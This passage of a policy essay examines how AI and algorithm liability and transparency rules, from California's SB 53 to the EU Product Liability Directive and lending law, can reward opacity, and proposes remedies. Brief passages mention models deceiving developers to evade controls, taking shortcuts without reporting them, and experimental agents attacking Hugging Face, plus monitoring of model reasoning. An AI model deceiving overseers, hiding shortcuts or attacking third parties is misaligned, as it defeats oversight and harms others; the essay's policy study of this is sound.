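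California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed at frontier developers. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act.

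| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Nearly the same | Those with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Testing | As the developer's own published framework provides | As the developer's own published framework provides | Required for four risks: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
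| Publication | The framework, plus a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Similar | Full reports go to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

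New York's act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three scope tests depend mainly on the computing power used in training, so no developer can escape them by making a model harder to read.

California requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and summarise the results, but it doesn't require any particular test. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

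One developer might promise to test every model for help with biological weapons, bring in outside evaluators and hold back any model that passes a stated threshold. Another might promise that its experts will assess each risk by suitable methods. Both can comply with the law if their frameworks cover the required topics, but the one that tests less also owes less, because it has far fewer results to publish and far fewer specific promises to break.

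A dispute of this kind arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for in models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If OpenAI had promised less in its framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the release.

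The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. Under SB 53, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that monitors its models' reasoning closely is more likely to find such deception, and have to report it, than one that monitors little and may honestly have nothing to report. Sellers in the economic models of product testing faced the same incentive to stay ignorant.

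The EU code reduces this incentive by requiring signatories to carry out evaluations, usually with independent evaluators involved, and the AI Office can also run its own. Signatories must report how they intend a model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the topics it should refuse, so they cannot avoid reporting these rules by leaving them unwritten. Most of this material goes to a regulator rather than the public, so it is less useful to private claimants. The code also mentions transparency into a model's reasoning as a possible safeguard, but does not require it. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the AI Act's own duties still bind both companies.

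New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The amended act follows California in letting developers set more of their own obligations.

### A better test as evidence of a worse one

Lawyers can use a developer's published test results against it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its system card, a report on the model's tests, included scores for the older GPT-4o. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent it one message at a time, but 73.5 percent in longer conversations, which are closer to how people use the product. The family's lawyers now cite the gap as evidence that the first score gave an illusion of safety.

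If OpenAI had never run the longer test, the lawyers would not have had that number. But they allege that OpenAI was at fault for testing too little, and they quote its own safety staff describing the work on GPT-4o as "squeezed". An ordinary negligence claim can thus penalise both a company that tests and publishes and one that does neither. OpenAI would have been safest if it had run the longer test before release and acted on the result. A developer that has already released a model has a weaker incentive to test, because a new test may reveal a problem the developer can no longer prevent.

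Legal exposure has not stopped large developers from publishing long safety reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, with sections on weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control and external testing. Legal exposure may still affect which tests a company chooses or how it words the results, but readers can't tell that from the finished report.

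### Secrecy about training data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, based at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 items covering how they build, describe and distribute their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. That edition covered a different set of companies and used stricter criteria, so the fall overstates the decline in transparency. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers found companies especially secretive about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

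Copyright suits give developers a strong reason to hide their training data. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed the model's training sources, including Books3, which contained pirated books. Three authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, relied on that list when they sued Meta on 7 July. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

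Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper before the suit was filed, so this may not have been a response to it, despite the timing. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-4's training data in March, citing competition and safety. Meta may have anticipated a claim, since other litigation over AI and copyright was already under way, or it may have copied OpenAI.

The legal risk has since grown. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, even though the judge had ruled that training on books could be fair use. A developer with similar files has a strong reason not to list them. Disclosing training data is the closest parallel among frontier developers to a scorecard with a forbidden line, because the disclosure itself identifies the possible violation. Copyright risk can't explain all the secrecy,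 though, because it gives a company no reason to hide how much computing power it used. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of training content, including the most heavily used web domains, which limits how much they can withhold to avoid this risk.

### Government evaluators inside companies

Members of Congress have begun to consider inspections that would not rely on what developers choose to record. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require approval before developers release an advanced model.

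Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators could ask for a test the company had decided against, and might notice if the company stopped keeping its models' reasoning, so developers would gain less by testing little. But if claimants could obtain the evaluators' notes, companies would have a new reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. And if evaluators spent most of their time on whatever was easiest to inspect, the company with the fullest records would attract the most findings, a problem that Lambin and Raizonville call regulatory opportunism.

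The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability applied regardless of what the developer knew, a victim of something like the Hugging Face attack would rely less on internal documents to win, and a developer would gain less by not writing them. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

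## Ways to write rules that do not favour opacity

Lawmakers can reduce the rewards for opacity without banning any design. They can write scope tests that don't exclude opaque systems, make opacity less of an advantage in court, and reduce the penalty for keeping honest records. Several of these remedies are already law somewhere, but seldom in the fields where rules favour opacity most.

### Covering decisions by their effect

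A rule can cover any system that decides, or strongly influences, whether someone gets a loan or a job, however its owner built it. California's civil rights rules already do this for hiring. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts all software as a product and covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A company can't escape it by training a model instead of writing its software's rules by hand, or the reverse.

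An effect test would, however, remove an advantage that legible designs now have. New York's hiring law exempts a manager's two-year experience cut-off, but under an effect test the same employer would have to send notices and keep records. This burden would be heaviest for small employers. Lawmakers can reduce it by scaling duties to the number of people affected, and by choosing duties that an employer with a readable rule can meet easily, such as supplying a copy of the rule.

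The test should also cover human judgement, as the Supreme Court's *Watson* ruling did for promotions. Otherwise an employer can still avoid the test by telling recruiters to use their discretion. It is difficult to prove how much a ranking influenced recruiters, but a law could presume influence if, say, 95 percent of decisions matched the software's recommendation, unless the employer showed otherwise.

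### The EU's new rules of evidence

The Product Liability Directive also changes how much opacity helps a maker in court. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A maker is liable for a defective product even if the maker was not careless, but the injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is hard if the product is a model nobody can interpret.

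Suppose an app recommends too much insulin, and a patient who follows the advice has a seizure. Article 9 lets the patient obtain evidence in four steps:

1. The patient sues and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the recommended dose and the hospital record.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within what is necessary and proportionate.
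3. If the evidence includes trade secrets, the court can limit who sees the documents or attends the hearing.
4. The court can order the maker to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the effort is proportionate.

The maker can also ask for the patient's evidence, such as a record of meals. Under the directive's recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the maker may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the information it has, so handing over a file of several million numbers may not be enough.

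Article 10 then sets out when the court must presume part of the patient's case:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
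| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for opacity. According to the recitals, machine learning is one factor that can make a case complex, and the patient need not explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. National courts often require a high degree of probability. If that meant 90 percent, and the evidence made a defect 60 percent likely, the patient would lose under the usual standard but could win under the presumption. With a dosing rule that fits on a page, the court would have less reason to relax the standard, and a maker with a sound rule could use it as a defence.

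Article 9 alone would leave makers with good records more exposed, because it requires makers to disclose only evidence that they hold. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that disclosure may extend to messages from in-house lawyers, which many EU countries do not protect. A maker that never tested its app has less to disclose. Article 10 offsets some of this advantage, because the court presumes a defect if another law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't.

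Businesses object that the presumptions are too vague. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them. It also reports that business leaders and lawyers at a March 2026 meeting warned that countries would apply the directive inconsistently and that litigation risk would rise. They have a point about inconsistency, since Finland and Sweden have already proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith. A company with a complex but safe product may also pay for some harm it did not cause. But difficulty alone doesn't trigger the presumption, because the patient must still show that a defect or causal link is likely.

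A more serious weakness is that a maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, so a maker gains nothing by failing to test. But this defence could reward opacity, because the maker of a model that nobody can fully explain might argue that nobody could have found the defect. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it.

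The directive also does not cover most of the decisions that matter in lending, hiring and content moderation, because it does not count discrimination or purely financial loss as damage. For example, it does not help a borrower who is refused a loan. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes, but not for purely financial losses.

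A separate AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have filled part of this gap. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want such a law back, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argues that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who supports bringing the law back.

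Even the law that did pass will take effect at different times in different countries, because people generally can't rely on a directive against a company until their country has put it into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to a Reed Smith review. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the bill passed that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026).

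### Presumptions for lenders and employers

For decisions outside product law, a legislature could go further and make owners prove their innocence, which Lambin and Raizonville think would strongly encourage explainability. Suppose the fine is $10 million, the chance of an audit is 20 percent, and 10 percent of owners are guilty and can never clear themselves. If innocent owners of legible systems succeed 95 percent of the time and innocent owners of opaque ones only half the time, the expected fines are

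legible: 0.20 × $10 million × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = $290,000

opaque: 0.20 × $10 million × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) = $1.1 million

These numbers are invented, but they show the idea's drawback as well as its strength. $900,000 of the opaque owner's $1.1 million would be for misconduct that never happened. The EU chose a lower standard of proof in difficult cases partly to avoid completely reversing the burden of proof.

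Cofone and Strandburg propose a gentler version in which an owner that fails to answer faces further disclosure rather than a fine. The owner first publishes how its decisions are distributed across social groups and an "error profile" (the rates at which it wrongly accepts and wrongly refuses people in each group). If the errors are lopsided or differ greatly between groups, the owner has to justify them. If it can't, a regulator or court can order it to reveal more about the system. None of this depends on whether anyone can read the model. It could also work in US lending after the retreat from disparate impact, because a disparity would start an inquiry without being unlawful in itself.

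Lenders would reply that they don't know their error rates, because they see which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg accept that the figures will often be estimates and would require owners to publish their methods too. They would treat a missing error profile as itself a warning, and suggest that policymakers might ban continued use of an algorithm without one. A ban seems harsh for a small lender that bought its scorecard, unless the vendor has to supply the figures, which Cofone and Strandburg also recommend.

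### Lighter duties and neutral audits

Rules can also reward legible designs directly. The FDA's exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review does this to some extent. A lending rule could, for example, require validation every year for boosted trees but only every two years for a readable scorecard.

This requires a definition of legibility. Rudin doubts that a single definition could suit every field, and owners will try to stretch whichever one is used. A lender, for example, could publish a 12-line table in which one line, worth half the points, is a "risk score" from a model nobody can read. A practical test would be to give an outside reviewer the table and 100 application files and see whether the reviewer could reproduce the decisions and explain where each input came from. This table would fail because the reviewer could not explain the risk score.

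Lighter duties are worth little if legible firms then attract more audits, the problem Lambin and Raizonville call regulatory opportunism. In their model, the regulator adds audits until the cost of one more equals the harm it expects to prevent:

cost of one more audit = K × (1 − p) × η(x)

Here K is the harm, 1 − p is the chance of misconduct and η(x) is the chance that an audit finds it. Suppose an opaque firm has a 10 percent chance of misconduct, and an audit would find it 20 percent of the time. A legible firm has a 5 percent chance of misconduct, and an audit would find it 90 percent of the time. The regulator then expects to prevent harm of 0.02K by auditing the opaque firm and 0.045K by auditing the legible one, although misconduct is half as likely at the legible firm.

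Lambin and Raizonville suggest that the legislature remove η(x) from the regulator's objective. The two figures would then be 0.10K and 0.05K, and the opaque firm would face more audits. In practice, an agency could choose which firms to audit by lottery, complaints or differences in outcomes, and publish its method in advance.

US workplace safety law has versions of both halves of this remedy. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry, and that they can get one by showing that they chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration exempts workplaces with approved safety programmes from routine inspections but still investigates complaints and deaths there.

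Neutral audits can make an agency with few inspectors waste effort on systems it can't understand, but they also give it a reason to learn to audit opaque models, for instance with the targeted checks that Blattner and colleagues tested. The exemptions need supervision too. Congress's audit office found in 2009 that some workplaces had stayed in the safety programme after fatal accidents, so a lender's lighter duties should end if its results go badly wrong.

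### Protecting honest self-tests

Since 1996, US lending law has let lenders withhold the results of some discrimination tests from regulators and claimants. The test must be voluntary, and if it shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must take appropriate corrective action. The privilege does not cover the test's existence, method or dates. A lender loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence.

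Regulation B limits its self-test privilege to tests that create facts the lender could not get from its existing credit records. The standard example is sending people of different races to ask about the same loan. Submitting invented applications under different names to a language model would probably count, since the answers would be new. A regression on last year's decisions would not count, although it may be the most useful test of boosted trees. A discussion in which a credit committee notices a suspicious postcode line and deletes it would not count either. Extending the privilege to design reviews would let the committee write down why it made the change.

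Under the privilege, people harmed by a lender lose access only to the lender's own analysis, which might not exist without the protection. They can still seek the model and past decisions and run their own tests. There is little public evidence on how often lenders use the privilege, so it is unclear whether it has led to more testing.

The US Environmental Protection Agency rewards companies for reporting their own violations. Under its audit policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, usually within 60 days. If the company meets the other conditions but didn't find the violation through systematic checks, the punitive part can be reduced by 75 percent. The agency can still recover money the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy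 excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

Results have been mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that companies mostly reported minor violations, such as missing paperwork. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Those companies may have been more conscientious to begin with, and comparing them with similar companies can only partly rule this out. Toffel and Short had also found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them. Protection for self-tests therefore seems to work best where companies already expect outside scrutiny.

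For automated decisions, combining the two policies might work better than either alone. The lender could keep a test private while it fixed the fault, but would have to report serious faults to the regulator and compensate the people affected. This would mainly remove the lender's advantage in not knowing what its model does. It would not favour a legible design in itself, as lighter duties would.

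### Details for regulators, results for the public

If a rule makes owners disclose every detail to everyone, they can't easily dismiss the risk of gaming. In The Regulatory Review, Talbert separates "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which reveals the decision criteria to the people the system is used to judge. Where gaming is a serious risk, Talbert would give regulators the details and tell individuals that an algorithm was involved, what general kinds of information it used and how to challenge the result. Owners would also have to report statistically significant disparities to regulators before complaints revealed them.

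Confidential filing would also protect the owner of a short points table from competitors who might copy it. Talbert cites the US Census Bureau's research data centres as a working example. Approved researchers analyse restricted records there in a secure environment, and the data stay private. Researchers could examine lending models in the same way.

Since 2019, Idaho has required builders of pretrial risk tools used in bail decisions to open their data and records to public inspection, and they can't refuse by claiming trade secrecy. This makes sense for a tool based on age and past offences, because defendants can't change those to get a better score. The rule would suit a platform's spam filter less well, because spammers could use what was disclosed to evade it.

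Confidential disclosure fails if the regulator does nothing with what it receives. Talbert proposes giving auditors more authority and individuals stronger rights to challenge decisions, arguing that publishing the criteria would only pass the enforcement problem to people who are not accountable for the outcome. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law makes this argument less convincing. Independent researchers and published error profiles are useful safeguards against an inactive regulator. Cofone and Strandburg think publishing error profiles raises no legitimate concern about gaming or trade secrets.

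Researchers also need data detailed enough for an audit. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They gave the simulated auditor aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Removing or anonymising parts of the individual records could greatly increase the auditor's errors, even when the task was simply to compare outcomes between groups. A model's owner could therefore appear cooperative while supplying data too poor to reveal a disparity. A secure data centre reduces that risk because it protects privacy by controlling access, so there is less need to remove or anonymise data.

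### A comparison with the best readable model

Rudin has proposed two rules that address the choice of design itself. The stronger would prohibit an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Organisations would then have to try readable methods, and everyone could see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model added.

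California's Safer Consumer Products rules impose a similar duty for chemicals. The maker of a listed product that contains a chemical of concern must analyse whether a safer alternative exists and report the results to the state. The maker may sometimes keep the chemical, but must explain why. No major lending or hiring law yet requires the same for opaque models.

Rudin's statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, limits the stronger rule to data that would fit in a spreadsheet and outcomes that are inherently uncertain. The rule would cover bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. Her best lending example is a 2018 competition for which the credit-scoring company FICO supplied loan data. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it, because they did not think an accurate readable one was possible.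 Newer algorithms have since produced models for the same data that fit on an index card and are as accurate as deep learning. Her medical example is 2HELPS2B, a points table that predicts seizures in critically ill patients.

Other evidence is less favourable to her. Blattner and colleagues found substantially larger errors with simple models, although those models used only five variables, and FinRegLab also found that complex credit models tended to perform better. If readable models are less accurate, a ban could lead lenders to refuse people who would have repaid. The reporting duty avoids this problem because it requires measuring the accuracy gap for each task instead of assuming there is none.

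A lender that wants to keep its tree-based model could sabotage the comparison by building a poor scorecard. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this, but few outsiders could tell that a scorecard was weak on purpose. It would be safer to let approved researchers build a competing model from the lender's data, or to have a regulator publish benchmarks based on pooled loan data.

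The law would also have to decide how much accuracy readability is worth. Rudin describes methods that search for the model with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the extra error one would accept to remove one line. With λ at 0.001, a 12-line scorecard that misclassifies 10 percent of cases gets 0.112, and a 40-line one that misclassifies 9 percent gets 0.130, so the shorter one wins. With λ at 0.0001, the values are 0.1012 and 0.094, and the longer one wins. No formula can choose λ. A legislature could set a tolerance instead, such as one percentage point of accuracy, and require a justification only from owners whose opaque model beats the best readable one by less than that.

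### A draft rule, costed and amended

A hypothetical draft rule for lenders covers scoring systems "derived from data by statistical methods" but excludes generative AI until further notice. A lender must validate a covered system every year, give reasons for refusals, and justify in writing each line of the system's points table, or each input if there is no table. To win a claim, a claimant must prove that the lender used an unlawful factor on purpose.

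The numbers in this example are invented. Compliance work costs $100 an hour, and a lost case costs $5 million. Each design has a 20 percent chance of having a fault, such as an unlawful penalty for certain postcodes. The chance of proof accounts for the chance that anyone sues.

| Under the draft, per year | Scorecard fitted to data | Boosted trees | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 120 hours | 300 hours | 0 |
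| Reasons for refusals | 40 hours | 160 hours | 0 |
| Written justifications | 120 hours | 60 hours | 0 |
| Cost of the work | $28,000 | $52,000 | $0 |
| Chance that a claimant proves a fault, if there is one | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Expected liability | $100,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $128,000 | $72,000 | $30,000 |

The scorecard is the most legible design and the most expensive to own. It costs $98,000 more than the language model, with $28,000 of the difference due to scope and $70,000 due to exposure. It needs less work than the trees, but its extra exposure outweighs that saving. If a lost case cost less than $1.5 million, the scorecard would be cheaper than the trees even under the draft.

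The drafters now make four changes, each added to the previous ones:

- Scope: the rule covers any system that decides loans. The language model needs 720 hours of work.
- Presumption: if approval rates differ greatly between groups, the court presumes an unlawful factor unless the lender shows otherwise. Claimants now prove real faults 10 percent of the time with the scorecard and 8 percent with the others. Lenders whose systems have no fault lose 0.5 percent of the time with the scorecard, 2 percent with the trees and 3 percent with the language model.
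- Duties: the scorecard's owner files its table confidentially with the regulator and validates it every second year, which cuts the work to an average of 120 hours a year. The other owners spend 100 more hours comparing their models with the best readable one.
- Self-tests: the law protects them if the lender fixes what it finds. Each owner spends 40 hours on testing, and the chance of a fault falls to 10 percent for the scorecard, 12 percent for the trees and 15 percent for the language model.

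| Total expected cost per year | Scorecard fitted to data | Boosted trees | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | $128,000 | $72,000 | $30,000 |
| After the scope change | $128,000 | $72,000 | $102,000 |
| After the presumption | $148,000 | $212,000 | $272,000 |
| After the change in duties | $132,000 | $222,000 | $282,000 |
| After protection for self-tests | $88,500 | $202,000 | $273,500 |

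Widening the scope still leaves the scorecard as the most expensive design. The presumption makes it the least expensive, but partly by penalising lenders whose models had no fault. Such cases account for half of the trees' $160,000 in expected liability when the presumption first takes effect.

The drafters could drop the presumption and keep the other three changes, which would bring the totals to $66,000 for the scorecard, $78,000 for the trees and $108,500 for the language model. This version still favours the scorecard, and nobody pays for a fault that did not exist, so it looks like the better option if these numbers are roughly right. However, if protected self-tests reduced the scorecard's faults only to 12 percent, the same rate as the trees, the scorecard would cost $76,000, just $2,000 less than the trees.

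A lender could still choose the trees under either version. With the presumption, the trees would have to save the lender more than $113,500 a year in bad loans compared with the scorecard. Without the presumption, they would have to save more than $12,000. Under the original draft, the lender had a $56,000 incentive to choose the trees even if they were no more accurate. Real drafters could replace the invented hours with estimates from a few lenders, but the chances of proof would be much harder to estimate.

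### Remedies for frontier models

Effect-based liability works well for frontier models. The Product Liability Directive will cover a commercial chatbot that causes injury or medically recognised psychological harm, and a claimant won't have to explain the model's inner workings to benefit from Article 10. But the directive would not have helped Hugging Face after the attack by OpenAI's experimental agents. It allows only natural persons to claim for their own damage, excludes property used only for work, and does not hold a maker liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. Stanciuc reports that the Dutch Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

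Protected self-tests may be even more useful here than in lending, because developers choose many of their own tests and publish the results. A developer could have a short period to investigate and correct a dangerous behaviour before claimants could get its test report, if it told the regulator immediately. Confidential access for regulators and vetted researchers also suits these models, because publishing a full account of how a model can help with a cyberattack would help attackers. Cofone and Strandburg extend their error profiles to generative and agentic systems, but errors are harder to measure when a model has thousands of uses. Regulators would probably have to start with a few uses, such as advice to people in crisis.

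Giving developers lighter duties for reasoning that looks readable is riskier, because they might train models to produce reassuring text. Google's accidental training run suggests that the models would still take shortcuts without mentioning them. Any reward should depend on whether the reasoning helps monitors catch planted misbehaviour.

Rudin's comparison cannot be applied to chatbots in its original form, because no points table can replace a chatbot. Rudin accepts that language generation, computer vision and speech recognition benefit from very complex models. But before adopting an architecture that moves more reasoning out of the written text, a developer could make a narrower comparison. It could train two small models, with and without the new architecture, and report how much capability the new architecture added and how many more planted faults the monitors missed.
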